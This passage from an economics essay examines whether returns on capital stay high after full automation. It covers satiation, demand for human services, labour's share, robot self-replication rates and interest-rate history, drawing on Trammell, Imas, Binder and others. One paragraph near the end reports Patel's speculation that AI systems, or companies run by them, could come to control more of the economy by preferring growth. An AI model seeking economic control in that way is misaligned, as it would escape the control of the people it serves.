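A worker who saves nothing gets most of the same benefit. Each year's wage buys 27 per cent more machine-made goods than the last because their price falls, and after twenty years it buys 128 times as many. Relative to wages, the untouched fortune grows by only 2 per cent a year. It would grow far faster relative to wages in Trammell and Patel's scenario, where machines can replace workers in everything. The wage would then depend on what a robot could do for the same money, and a fortune that grew by 30 per cent a year, measured in robots, would outgrow the wage by nearly 30 per cent a year.

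The low return would also affect the rich most. In another example in the Forethought essay, with five units of machine services and one of human services per person, someone with less than about 38 per cent of the average budget buys no human services. As a person's budget grows without limit, the share spent on human services approaches five sixths. At the same rates of 30 and 2 per cent, a poor saver would earn 30 per cent a year, measured in the goods they buy, and a very rich one about 6 per cent. Imas expects rich people facing this lower return to invest less and consume more, which would slow the growth of the largest fortunes.

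Some owners might not respond this way, because the fourth premise doesn't apply to everybody. Trammell pointed out in the conversation that people who don't become satiated, perhaps because they want to explore the universe, have more reason to save and will eventually hold most of the wealth. Imas answered that industrialists have usually accumulated fortunes to win admiration, and spent them on things like libraries. Their deaths have also helped break up great fortunes, though Trammell and Patel have suggested that technology could let people live indefinitely or control what their heirs do.

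Ownership of machines could therefore become extremely concentrated even if returns measured in human services stayed at 2 per cent a year. An owner who began with a millionth of all robots and reinvested everything would have as many as everyone else combined after about a century, if the others carried on as before. At market prices, that holding would buy only about seven times as many human services as the original one.

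If such owners also started buying other people's robots, their demand would support the price, and returns and capital's share of income would both rise. Trammell thinks that two people competing to own the most capital could in principle push capital's share to 100 per cent. The second premise would then fail for the economy as a whole, even if nearly everybody already had all the machine-made goods they wanted.

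Trammell and Patel think a highly progressive global tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality after full automation, unless the rich become far more philanthropic. If satiation had kept labour's share high instead, a government that collected a constant fraction of all robots would receive more of them every year and could hand out machine-made goods very generously. But the value of this revenue, measured in human services, would fall by more than a tenth a year, so the tax would pay for fewer nurses each year.

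## Whether demand for machine-made goods runs out

The return on a typical basket falls further when people shift their spending from machine-made goods to human services. Imas expects a strong shift, while Trammell doubts that it will last.

### From farms to services

In 1900 about 40 per cent of American workers worked in farming, and now fewer than 2 per cent do. Machines made food plentiful and cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent more of their growing incomes on manufactured goods and later on services. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts that AI will likewise shrink the share of spending that goes to whatever it can produce, and that the money will move to the relational sector.

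Spending can shift from machine-made goods to human services through a price effect and an income effect. The price effect occurs if, for example, food becomes cheaper and people buy only a little more of it. They then spend less on food relative to services, which are harder to automate and so become relatively expensive. Economists call this rise in the cost of services Baumol's cost disease. The income effect occurs because cheaper food leaves people richer, and richer people want a different mix of goods. Imas relies mainly on the income effect, because it would shift spending towards human services even if machines improved equally fast at everything.

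Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, measured both effects. In US household records from 1999 to 2010, an average household with 1 per cent more to spend bought 0.37 per cent more food to eat at home, 0.83 per cent more manufactured goods and 1.20 per cent more services. The pattern was similar for households above and below the median income. Across 39 countries since the Second World War, they found that income effects account for over 73 per cent of the movement of workers between sectors that their model predicts. Imas, citing the 2021 version of the paper, gives a figure of over 75 per cent.

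This is weaker support for Imas than it seems. Comin and colleagues count housing, utilities and television subscriptions as services, and these pay relatively little of their revenue to workers. The income effect also fades as services grow, because a sector that already takes most of people's budgets can't grow much faster than those budgets. In 2000, a 1 per cent rise in total spending raised spending on services by 1.29 per cent in Tanzania but by only 1.04 per cent in the Netherlands. At the Dutch rate, doubling total spending would raise services' share of it from, say, 70 to 72 per cent.

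Hubmer (2018), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, traced Americans' spending on 362 goods and services back through the supply chain to find out how much of it went to workers, and combined this with the spending records of about 92,000 households. Labour's share of what a household spent was 6 to 8 percentage points higher near the top of the income distribution than near the bottom. Hubmer's *Supplement to "The Race Between Preferences and Technology"* (2023) breaks the pattern down by category, with averages for 1982 to 2012.

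| Category | Extra spending by a household with a 1% larger budget | Labour's share of the money spent |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.46% | 17% |
| Utilities | 0.70% | 43% |
| Health care and social assistance | 1.35% | 75% |
| Education | 1.43% | 79% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 1.68% | 71% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 1.97% | 66% |

Hubmer found almost no link between luxuries and labour when he divided consumption only into services and manufactured goods, because labour's share is about the same in both. So the rise of services in general doesn't reliably show how much people spend on each other's work.

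Even the finer data come from a time when most of this work needed people. A rich family that hired a tutor may have wanted a human being, or may have wanted good teaching, which only a human could then provide. In the second case, the family will switch to machines once machines teach equally well. Its growing income will then keep up the return on a typical basket instead of lowering it.

### Paying for a human maker

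Imas thinks many customers want a person involved. Starbucks automated much of its coffee-making to save money, then concluded this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas for each shop. One company's change of strategy proves little, but Imas has also run experiments on why people might pay for human involvement.

Imas and Kristof Madarasz tested whether people want something more when others can't have it. Participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a randomly chosen group of people couldn't get it. The participants were anonymous, so they were not showing off, and because the exclusion was random, they could not infer anything from it about the product's quality.

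Imas and Graelin Mandel then had people bid real money for art prints. They told participants that either a person or AI had made the print, and that there was either one copy or 500. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent, but that of an AI-made print by only 21 per cent. In the conversation with Patel, Imas made the stronger claim that the number of copies made no difference to the value of the AI prints. He explains the weaker effect of exclusivity on AI prints by saying that people see AI work as something anyone could reproduce.

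Imas argues that people don't tire of exclusivity the way they tire of food, because they judge what they have against what others have. If he is right, they will spend a growing share of their income on human work, and the return on capital, measured in a typical basket of goods and services, will fall.

Other research on images has mixed results. Columbia Business School describes six experiments with 2,965 participants, in which people who compared art by humans and by AI often found the human work more impressive. But in a study by Goldberg and Lam, reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business, customers of an online marketplace with nearly 500 million images and videos chose AI-generated images over human-made ones. Many of these customers needed a picture for an article or a pamphlet, so they had little reason to care who made it. Both results can hold if people pay extra for human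 work only when they want a connection with the person who made it.

None of these studies measures what share of income people would spend on human work if machines could do everything else. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say which jobs are relational. He proposed asking customers how much they would pay for a service if a machine did every task, and how much if a person still did one of them.

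### Labour's share since 1950

If richer people buy more labour-intensive goods, economic growth should have raised labour's share of income in the United States. Instead the share was roughly stable until about 1980 and then fell. Hubmer attributes this to firms replacing workers with equipment as it became cheaper.

To find out how readily firms substitute capital for labour, Hubmer compared goods whose production uses a lot of equipment with goods that rely more on buildings. Between 1982 and 2007 the quality-adjusted price of equipment fell by 6.3 per cent a year, while the price of buildings stayed comparatively flat. Labour's share fell most for the goods that used the most equipment. From this Hubmer estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 1.35, which means cheaper machines raise capital's share. He then used a model to separate the causes of the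 change in labour's share.

| Effect on labour's share, in percentage points | 1950–1982 | 1982–2007 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms replace workers with cheaper capital | −3.6 | −8.0 | −11.6 |
| Richer households buy more labour-intensive goods | +4.2 | +3.5 | +7.7 |
| Households switch to goods that have become cheaper | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Total change in the model | +0.4 | −5.5 | −5.0 |
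| Actual change | +0.2 | −6.8 | −6.6 |

The Forethought essay counts cheaper capital among the forces that could have supported labour's share, but this is Trammell's interpretation of the evidence. Hubmer himself concludes that cheaper equipment pushed labour's share down, including in the published paper, *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2023).

Trammell acknowledges the disagreement in a footnote to the Forethought essay. He thinks that accumulating capital would have lowered capital's share if inventors and entrepreneurs had not kept finding new uses for it. *The Decline of the Labor Share* (Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei-Faccioli, 2020) gives this view some support. It uses US time-series data and finds that capital and labour are complements, and that automation was the main cause of the decline in labour's share.

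Machines can take a growing share of income simply by becoming cheaper if Hubmer is right, but if Trammell is right, their share grows only while people keep inventing new uses for them. In Trammell's case, the return on a typical basket would fall if invention slowed. We cannot use the historical decomposition to work out what investors earned, because Hubmer assumes in the main calculation that each dollar of capital always earns the same rent.

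### New goods

Trammell expects people to keep inventing new goods. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who reasons that people will one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they can use, and will then spend nearly everything on singers. A thousand years later people are much richer, but they spend the money on new things such as cars and smartphones, and the share of spending that goes to singers is still close to zero.

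The imaginary economist wrongly assumed that the list of goods would never change, and a forecast that people will tire of machine-made goods could fail for the same reason. But singing suits Trammell's argument because one recording can reach millions of listeners, while nurses can't multiply their work this way. Imas counts nursing, teaching and hospitality as relational too, and says such services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

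Struck and Velic (2019), in *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, argue that labour still receives a large share of income after centuries of automation because demand has shifted towards ever more sophisticated goods. New goods such as cars, which workers made, may therefore have helped workers in the past. If robots could make each new product from the day of its invention, new goods would help the owners of machines instead.

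Trammell's other example is Coca-Cola, whose original drink fell from over 50 per cent of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20 per cent today, although only one company could make it and many people were loyal to it. As Americans bought more soda, rival firms invented alternatives. Trammell thinks human services could lose market share in the same way, since being provided by humans may not protect them from new alternatives. The analogy is weaker where people want a relationship with a particular person, and Trammell notes that people spend more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch computers play.

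Imas answers that in the historical examples, industrial goods displaced craftsmen when most households were short of money and so were bound to choose a cheap machine-made shirt. Once such goods cost almost nothing, people may spend their money on human work again, as the very rich already do. Trammell replied in a comment on Imas's essay that the spending of today's rich is a poor guide to future spending, because they can buy only what already exists. The spending of a person in medieval England with 40 times the average income would have told us little about how an American with $40,000 spends it in 2026.

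In the Forethought essay's extended model, machine-made goods can provide only a limited amount of satisfaction at any time, but machines can also do research that raises the limit. When people are close to the limit, an extra machine is valuable mainly for research, so labour's share depends on how quickly research raises the limit. If doubling the number of machines raises the limit by 41 per cent, the value of one more machine falls by 29 per cent, and the total value of the machines rises by 41 per cent relative to human services. If each doubling instead adds the same fixed amount to the limit, the value of one more machine halves and their total value doesn't change. If each doubling adds less than the one before, their total value shrinks and labour's share rises.

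Trammell thinks the limit will rise quickly enough to keep capital's share from falling, because advanced AI could invent an almost endless range of things. The return on a typical basket would then stay high, although much of the income might go to research. In the United States, research and development has already grown from less than 1 per cent of GDP before 1950 to 3.5 per cent. People may also invent new kinds of human services, but Trammell points out that these are limited to what humans can do.

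### Contests, time and other scarce things

People also buy some goods to get ahead of one another, which Trammell calls contest goods. His examples include weapons, legal services, marketing and cybersecurity. Suppose the result of a lawsuit depends on each side's share of the total legal effort. If both sides double their robot lawyers, one more lawyer makes half as much difference. The price halves while the quantity doubles, so total spending stays the same relative to human services.

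Spending on a contest can also grow or shrink. Once both sides of a lawsuit have examined every argument, more lawyers may be useless. But in a war, the larger army may be almost certain to win when both are huge, so each side has reason to keep adding to its forces. Contest goods therefore stop labour's share from rising to 100 per cent, and they raise the return on a typical basket as statisticians would measure it. The benefit to investors is less clear, because a country whose robot army grows by 30 per cent a year is no safer if its rivals' armies grow just as fast.

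Human services also compete with machine-made entertainment for the customer's time. In another of Trammell's formulas, an hour with a person is always worth the same, while an hour with machines becomes more valuable as they improve. Once the machine hour is worth more, people stop using human services. This result is too extreme, because the formula does not allow people to get bored with one kind of entertainment. Trammell also notes that customers can enjoy the results of a lot of work in a short time, for example when a musician plays a song that took years to write. Even a gradual loss of interest in human performances would raise the return measured in human services.

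Natural beaches, historical artefacts and fast private roads would stay scarce in a world full of robots. Spending on them would lower the return on a typical basket without raising labour's share. Neither natural resources nor human performers dominate spending today. Mining accounts for 1.2 per cent of US GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1 per cent, and little more than half of that goes to wages.

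### What happened to computing

Computing is the closest we have to a test of whether demand for a machine-made good runs out. Patel said in the June conversation that the number of transistors has grown at least a trillion-fold, and he cited a finding by the economist Chad Jones that computing's share of the economy has been falling.

We would expect this under Trammell's pessimistic version of Moore's law. If the price of computing halves every 18 months and total spending in the economy grows by 5 per cent a year, the quantity of computing has to grow by 67 per cent a year to keep its share of spending constant. If the quantity grows more slowly, that share falls, even if the quantity is still rising very fast. A smaller share lowers the return on a typical basket, because cheaper computing then reduces the cost of what people buy by less.

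AI may have reversed the trend. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI computing has grown far faster than the economy, and even some older AI chips have become more expensive to rent. Imas sees this as an example of Trammell's argument about new goods, because AI gave people a new reason to want computing.

Oil has a similar history. People first used it mainly in lamps, then in cars, aircraft and plastics. Trammell says its share of GDP rose while production grew a thousand-fold. In both cases the new use came many years after the original product, so an investor could face a long period of low returns on a typical basket even if satiation were only temporary.

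### People who want wealth for its own sake

Some people may never have enough of what machines provide. Trammell's examples include philanthropists who would pay to create ever more happy artificial minds, and people who want to live as long as possible. But at a discount rate of 2 per cent, 100 more years of life are worth 86 per cent as much as living for ever, so only very patient people would keep paying for more.

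Others want to own things. Patel observed that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which builds data centres with money it could pay out to him. Rich people can also compete for status by owning sports teams, newspapers or rocket companies. So the desire for exclusivity that Imas found in his experiments could lead them to invest more instead of hiring more people.

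A few such people could eventually push labour's share down without raising the return measured in human services. Suppose a group of accumulators own robots worth half a year of the whole economy's wages, and spend all the rent on more robots. As in the earlier example, the number of robots grows by 30 per cent a year and their price falls by 22 per cent. The group's holding therefore grows by 2 per cent a year in terms of human services, while total wages stay the same. If we ignore everyone else's robots, the group's rent rises from about a tenth of all income to 46 per cent after a century and 86 per cent after two. The return measured in human services, such as ballet tickets, remains only 2 per cent throughout.

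If accumulators bought other people's robots, as Trammell expects, they would support the price and could raise that return. But someone who sells robots to buy ballet tickets has no use for more machine-made goods, so accumulators would have to pay with their own work, or with land and other scarce things. In this example, they can support the price only until they run out of these.

If the accumulators enjoy the ballet and are simply more patient than other people, they will lower the return instead. Someone who discounts the future at 1 per cent will keep saving even when the return, measured in ballet tickets, is only 1 per cent. As such people come to own most of the wealth, the return will fall towards 1 per cent.

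Death and philanthropy could still break up such fortunes. Imas replied to Patel that titans of industry have built libraries and that everybody dies, and Trammell mentioned heirs who squandered their inheritance and foundations that spent it. Such losses matter more when returns are low. At 2 per cent a year, a fortune measured in human services grows by 81 per cent in 30 years, so each generation would only have to waste or give away 45 per cent of it to cancel the growth. Patel objected that past heirs fell behind partly because they had no easy way to invest in the whole economy. An index fund now makes this much easier, and a trust could prevent heirs from spending the money. Imas had no answer to the possibility that wealth becomes so concentrated that a few exceptions would be enough to matter.

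AI systems could also accumulate capital. Patel suggested that they, or companies run by them, would come to control more of the economy if they preferred growth to consumption such as concerts, because they would grow faster. Imas saw no reason to expect an AI that made its own decisions to prefer dealing with people. He added that if AIs could own themselves, the measured shares of labour and capital would depend entirely on how accountants classified the AIs.

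## Whether machines can be made without human labour

As people get closer to having enough of what machines provide, they will pay less for each additional machine. But the price of new machines can keep falling only if they also become cheaper to build, because producers won't keep building them at a loss. The human work needed to build a machine therefore sets a floor on its price. If each robot takes 400 hours of human work, from mining the materials to loading the finished robot for shipment, its price can't stay below 400 hours' wages, however many robots there are.

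The price floor drops when people find ways to do the job in fewer hours. This is how computers could become thousands of times cheaper while their makers still employed people at every stage. But in Trammell's example, the price keeps falling simply because robots multiply, which requires a whole supply chain that runs without human labour.

### Tracing the wages in a robot

The network-adjusted capital share measures how close a product is to being made without human labour. It is the fraction of spending on the product that goes to capital instead of labour, once the money is traced back through every supplier.

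Suppose an assembly plant without workers buys parts for $12,000 and sells the finished robot for $20,000, leaving its owner $8,000. Capital's share is 100 per cent if we count only this last step. The workshops that make the parts pay $9,000 in wages and leave $3,000 for the owners of the tools. Across both steps, capital receives $11,000 of the $20,000, or 55 per cent. Trammell also counts the work that went into the machines themselves. If $3,000 of the plant owner's $8,000 pays the wages of people who build replacement assembly machines, capital's share falls to 40 per cent.

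The share also limits how far cheaper capital could reduce the price. At $30 an hour, the $12,000 of wages pays for 400 hours of work. If each robot still took 400 hours, its price could fall by at most 40 per cent relative to wages, even if the owners of machines and tools earned nothing. A share of 99 per cent would allow a fall of 99 per cent, and Trammell's hundredfold robots could reach that limit in about a year. After that, nearly the whole price of a robot would be wages.

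Trammell told Patel that nobody has yet completely automated anything in this sense. Capital's share for US computer and electronic products is around 50 per cent and "very stable", so free capital would only halve their price relative to wages. But Trammell expects the share to reach 100 per cent for at least some goods.

*Tracking the economic singularity* presents the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker, which follows this share along with interest rates, energy use and other signs of explosive growth. Trammell is on the research team, so the tracker is not an independent check on the figure. In the update of 1 July 2026, the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any sector was flat and below its peak from earlier this century. The lab rates both as "neutral evidence".

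To assign these ratings, the researchers fit a trend to each series up to 2019, simulate how far the series might drift by chance from the trend's 2010 level, and compare the latest one-year average with the simulations. A value above the 80th percentile counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one above the 95th as strong evidence. Capital's share of all income gets the "strong" rating, but this is weak evidence about AI in particular. Because the comparison is with 2010, a series can get the rating just because an old upward trend continued. The increase also seems to have come from products other than electronics, and electronics matter most for machines that build machines.

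However, decades of stability are only weak evidence that the share will stay flat. If robots became able to do the remaining jobs in electronics factories and mines, the share could rise quickly.

### How fast capital could reproduce itself

If machines could do every job, growth would depend on how quickly factories, machines and power plants could produce more of themselves. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates that rate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Government input-output tables show what each industry buys from the others to produce a dollar of output. Binder took the US tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries, and added how much equipment and how many buildings each industry needs and how fast these wear out. These data give the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if all output went into further production rather than consumption.

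Suppose that in an economy with a single industry, a dollar of annual output requires 60 cents' worth of equipment and uses up 50 cents' worth of materials, and that 8 cents' worth of the equipment wears out each year. After replacing the materials and worn-out equipment, 42 cents are left to buy new equipment, so the stock of equipment grows at 42/60, or 70 per cent a year. With continuous reinvestment, it doubles in about a year.

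Binder replaces human workers with robots that cost $30,000 each and servers that each do the work of over a hundred people. These costs hardly affect growth, because a robot earning $30 an hour almost around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks. Growth depends much more on how much machinery, metal and construction it takes to produce more machinery, metal and buildings.

Construction delays matter more. A factory that takes two years to build produces nothing in the meantime, while capital elsewhere is doubling. Suppose machines can produce 80 per cent of their own value in new machines each year. Without delays, their number doubles in 10 months. If each new machine takes two years to come into use, doubling takes 22 months. Making machines twice as productive would then cut the doubling time only from 22 months to 15, compared with a cut from 10 months to five without delays.

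Binder's main estimates assume an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. A six-month delay corresponds to about a year of construction, because builders add materials gradually and the average material waits about half that time. With these delays, the economy doubles every 1.2 years if plants run as hard as they could in a national emergency, and every nine months if they run nonstop.

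In a later part of the series, producers can change their methods. Factories without people need no offices or payroll departments, and when capital doubles within a year, it makes sense to build cheap machines that wear out early. Old techniques also become attractive again, because American industry has replaced workers with machinery since 1947, and this has more than halved the rate at which its capital could reproduce itself if labour were free. When robots are cheap, a 1947 steel mill with 50 workers and few machines may be a better model than a modern mill with five workers and many machines. With such changes, Binder's central range for the doubling time is four to eight months, but several of the changes rest on rough guesses, such as how flimsy a machine can be and still work.

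Each of these doubling times implies an own rate of return, because an owner's capital grows at that rate if they reinvest everything. The table applies these rates to the earlier two-sector example, where investors earn 2 per cent a year measured in human services.

| Doubling time | Own rate of return | Yearly fall in machine prices relative to human services | Return if human services are 60% of spending | Return if human services are 90% of spending |
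|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 years | 78% | 43% | 27% | 8% |
| 9 months | 152% | 60% | 46% | 12% |
| 4 months | 700% | 87% | 132% | 25% |

Even the fastest of these economies doubles far more slowly than Trammell's hundredfold robots, which would double in less than two months. But all of them have a much higher own rate than the 30 per cent in the earlier example, and prices fall correspondingly faster. People would consume part of the output, which would slow growth but not change the own rate. With moderate saving, Binder's economy takes 2.2 years to double instead of 1.2. Binder also estimates that today's economy, with its many services and consumer goods, would need several years to shift to the fastest-growing mix of industries.

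### When a few tasks still need people

Binder assumes full automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, study the transition to it, and the case where the economy never fully automates. In their model, production consists of many tasks, and either a machine or a person can do each one. The tasks substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of 0.3, so even if all tasks but one had unlimited output, the remaining task would limit total output. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links.

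Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that now account for a fraction s of spending, and nothing else changes. With an elasticity of σ, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti assume that work a person could do remotely at a computer accounts for about a third of GDP. The gain from unlimited free work of this kind depends heavily on σ, which measures how well one task can substitute for another. GDP would rise by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3, rise by 50 per cent with σ at ½, and more than triple with σ at ¾. If machines took over everything except tasks worth 5 per cent of spending, output would rise 3.6-fold. After that, output could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks, and nearly all income would go to the people doing them.

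Jones and Tonetti measured the pace of automation by having ChatGPT list the tasks in several industries and estimate when machines took over each, a step they call "heroic". By these estimates, machines in US private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have since 1950. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap could be as small as 0.1 points.

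They then project that if machines keep improving as they have in private business, economic growth would reach only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 would be 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improved as fast as in the computer industry, growth would pass 6 per cent by 2030, and incomes would become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

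In both futures, capital's share of income eventually reaches 100 per cent if machines take over every task, and falls to zero if a few tasks always need people. It settles at around 36 per cent in an intermediate case where human tasks dwindle but never disappear. In the slower future, growth follows almost the same path in all three cases for about 75 years, so for decades an investor could not tell from growth figures alone which case was coming.

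A newer model that Jones helped to build, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), allows for faster change. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and people still do the rest, while GDP grows by 15 per cent a year and labour's share drops from 60 to 45 per cent. In the most modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

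Binder disagrees with Jones and Tonetti less than their growth rates suggest. Jones and Tonetti use a one-good model, so a task that needs people holds back robot production as much as everything else. But their examples of lasting human work include running a kindergarten classroom, playing professional sport and helping a patient with dementia through the night, none of which is a step in making robots. If people were needed only for tasks like these, robots could multiply at roughly Binder's pace while their price fell as Trammell describes.

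Two of their other examples, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal, could well delay a new factory. If making robots still requires people to do such work, investors earn low returns because labour is scarce. Robot prices depend less on how much of the economy is automated than on whether the remaining human workers are in the robot supply chain or in other jobs, such as teaching.

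### Land, energy and minerals

Natural resources can also set a minimum price for machines, which automation doesn't remove. The network-adjusted capital share would not show this minimum, because it divides payments only between labour and capital and so counts a mine owner's royalties as capital income. A robot's capital share could be 100 per cent even though its price can't fall below the cost of the copper in it.

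Binder expects minerals to slow growth very little at first. Miners dig up the richest ore first, and poorer ore takes more equipment per tonne of metal. Copper ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. If the economy grew tenfold, the copper content might drop to 0.15 per cent, and a tonne of copper would need 3.3 times as much mining capital. Iron, which heavy industry needs in far larger amounts, would require at most 1.4 times as much. Mining is only about 4 per cent of the supply chain for investment goods, so a realistic rise in equipment per tonne over the first few doublings lowers the maximum growth rate from about 79 to 77 per cent a year. Manufacturers can also replace copper with aluminium in most electrical uses, if they accept somewhat bulkier cables and motors.

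Oil is a tighter limit. Binder estimates that producing the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the oil reserves. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate. An economy running on nuclear power, or on solar power with batteries, would grow more slowly because these sources need more capital per unit of energy. Binder nevertheless argued in an interview with Forethought that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has found so far that electricity generation is growing slightly faster than its historical average and that total energy use is growing at about its usual rate.

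Binder's mineral estimates stop at a tenfold expansion, which takes about four years at a doubling time of 1.2 years. Below a grade of roughly 0.1 per cent, copper atoms are locked into ordinary rock, and the energy needed to extract them may jump a hundredfold or more. But in the earlier example with an e of 2, a tenfold expansion in the number of machines would be enough to make machine services 99 per cent cheaper relative to human services. If satiation were stronger, the same fall in price would require fewer minerals.

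Binder's calculation includes only things that people or machines can produce, so land doesn't appear as a limit. If land or another natural resource did become the bottleneck, its owners would take the income. Suppose a robot produces $50,000 worth of goods a year, needs the electricity from one plot of land, and has to earn $14,000 to break even. While plots are plentiful, they cost almost nothing to rent. Once there are more robots than plots, robot owners outbid one another until the rent reaches $36,000. Robot owners then earn only an ordinary return, and nobody has a reason to build more robots.

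Returns on new machines would be low in this case, but labour's share could be low as well. The gains would go to people who had bought the land before the robots needed it, or to the public if the state owned or taxed it.

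## Interest rates when capital goods became cheaper

No economy has yet had robots that build robots without human help. The nearest historical test is the period since about 1980, when capital goods became roughly 30 per cent cheaper relative to consumption in advanced economies. Long-term real interest rates fell worldwide over the same decades, by about 4.5 percentage points on Rachel and Smith's estimate. Thwaites (2015) argues in *Why are real interest rates so low?* that cheaper capital goods caused part of this fall.

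The better-known explanations for low interest rates are ageing populations, rising inequality, and surplus savings in emerging markets. Thwaites accepts that each has merit, but all three increase the supply of savings, which should have raised investment. Instead, industrialised countries invested a shrinking share of GDP. He therefore looked for something that had reduced the demand for savings.

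### Retirement savings and cheaper machines

In Thwaites's model, adult life has three periods of twenty years. People work in the first two. They buy a house when young, mostly on credit, and sell it when they retire. Their savings pay for machines or go to younger people as loans. Better technology then cuts the price of a machine by 30 per cent over twenty years.

Owners of machines take a capital loss when machine prices fall. With wear of 5 per cent a year, about 36 per cent of a machine is left after twenty years, and a 30 per cent fall in price removes a further 11 per cent of the original investment. If rents did not change, this loss would lower an annual return of 3 per cent to about 2.7 per cent.

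When machines become cheaper, savers can buy more of them for the same money, but each machine adds less to output as machines become more plentiful. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour determines which effect is larger. Thwaites sets it at 0.7. At that value, if a pound of savings buys 10 per cent more machines and total output hardly changes, an extra machine adds about 13 per cent less than before, and the pound earns about 4 per cent less rent. Firms therefore compete less for savings, and the interest rate falls.

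Cheaper credit lets people pay more for houses. The supply of houses in the model is fixed, so their price rises and the young borrow more to buy them. Older people lend the young money they would otherwise have invested in machines.

Thwaites chose the other numbers so that the economy starts with an interest rate of 3 per cent, capital receives a third of income and housing is worth about three times annual GDP. Once machine prices settle at their new level, the interest rate is 0.2 percentage points lower. Investment spending is lower by about 1 per cent of GDP, house prices are about 10 per cent higher relative to GDP, and the debt of young households has grown by about 20 per cent of GDP. An earlier version, Thwaites (2014), also included a case in which households could not borrow. The interest rate then fell by 0.6 percentage points, because savers had fewer alternatives to machines.

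The capital loss lasts only while prices are falling, but machines remain abundant afterwards. The path of interest rates to their new level depends on what people expect. If they foresee the price fall, rates first rise, because young people borrow and spend more when they expect to be richer and own more expensive houses. Thwaites suggests that this could help to explain the high real rates of the 1980s. If nobody foresees the price fall, rates decline steadily from the moment it happens. The path also depends on when savers are assumed to buy their machines, which matters a lot when each period lasts twenty years. The final interest rate does not depend on this timing.

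Thwaites developed the work further with Rana Sajedi, and the *IMF Economic Review* published Sajedi and Thwaites (2016) under the same main title. In slides from that June, Thwaites (2016) reported that the effects looked somewhat larger in an unfinished version with 15 periods, in which people could also choose how much to work, but he still called the effect "modest".

### Why savers might accept a very low return

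In the growth models economists use most often, households plan as if they will live forever. Cheaper machines can't permanently lower the interest rate in these models, because the rate always returns to the household's rate of impatience plus an allowance for growth. *For macroeconomists* (2014), a post on the blog Mainly Macro, explains that Thwaites's result therefore needs a model with overlapping generations, in which people earn when young and must save for old age.

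The post describes a simpler version in which people work only when young and always save the same fraction of their wages. This version supports Imas's claim more than the models with immortal households do. In it, total wealth is a fixed multiple of wages, so the return on wealth depends directly on how income divides between capital and labour. Suppose savers hold wealth worth 6.25 years of wages, and machines wear out at 5 per cent a year.

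| Labour's share of income | Capital income as a fraction of wages | Return before wear | Return after wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 50% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| 70% | 43% | 6.9% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 11% | 1.8% | −3.2% |

When labour's share is 90 per cent, savers lose money every year but still save, because they would otherwise have nothing to live on in retirement. Households that lived forever would stop buying machines long before their returns fell that low.

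Houses prevent such a collapse in returns in Thwaites's full model. As the interest rate approaches zero, owning a house that never wears out costs almost nothing, so buyers bid its price up without limit. Expensive houses then absorb retirement savings that would otherwise go into more machines. An ageing society with plenty of land or government debt could therefore have a high labour share without negative returns, though rising land prices would greatly enrich older homeowners.

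### How much of the fall cheaper capital explains

Rachel and Smith attribute about half a percentage point of the worldwide fall in interest rates to cheaper capital goods. They compare how much people worldwide want to save and to invest at each interest rate. Ageing and inequality had increased the desire to save, yet actual saving and investment stayed stable as shares of world GDP for thirty years. Rachel and Smith infer that the desire to invest had weakened, partly because the same projects cost less than before.

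A made-up example shows how such an estimate works. Suppose cheaper machines reduce desired investment by 1 per cent of GDP at every interest rate, and each one-percentage-point fall in the rate raises investment by 1.2 per cent of GDP and lowers saving by 0.8 per cent. The rate then has to fall by half a point to bring saving and investment back into balance. If people responded half as strongly to interest rates, it would have to fall by a full point. Rachel and Smith acknowledge "huge uncertainty" about their results.

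| Cause | Fall in the global real interest rate since the 1980s, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Lower expected growth | 1.0 |
| Demographic change | 0.9 |
| Wider gap between safe interest rates and the return on capital | 0.7 |
| Cheaper capital goods | 0.5 |
| Higher inequality | 0.45 |
| More saving by emerging-market governments | 0.25 |
| Less public investment | 0.2 |
| Unexplained | 0.5 |
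| Total | 4.5 |

Other studies divide the fall in interest rates among its causes quite differently. In *Population Aging and the Macroeconomy*, Lisack, Sajedi and Thwaites (2021) attribute about three quarters of a fall of roughly 2.1 percentage points to ageing. Sajedi and Thwaites had earlier argued that falling capital goods prices helped lower interest rates, and this later estimate leaves less of the fall for those prices to explain.

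Eichengreen compared four explanations of low interest rates with the long historical record and found most support for the falling price of investment goods. He saw little sign of a growing global savings glut after 1980, apart from a temporary increase when China was saving heavily. Population ageing appeared to reduce saving and investment about equally, and so to have little effect on interest rates.

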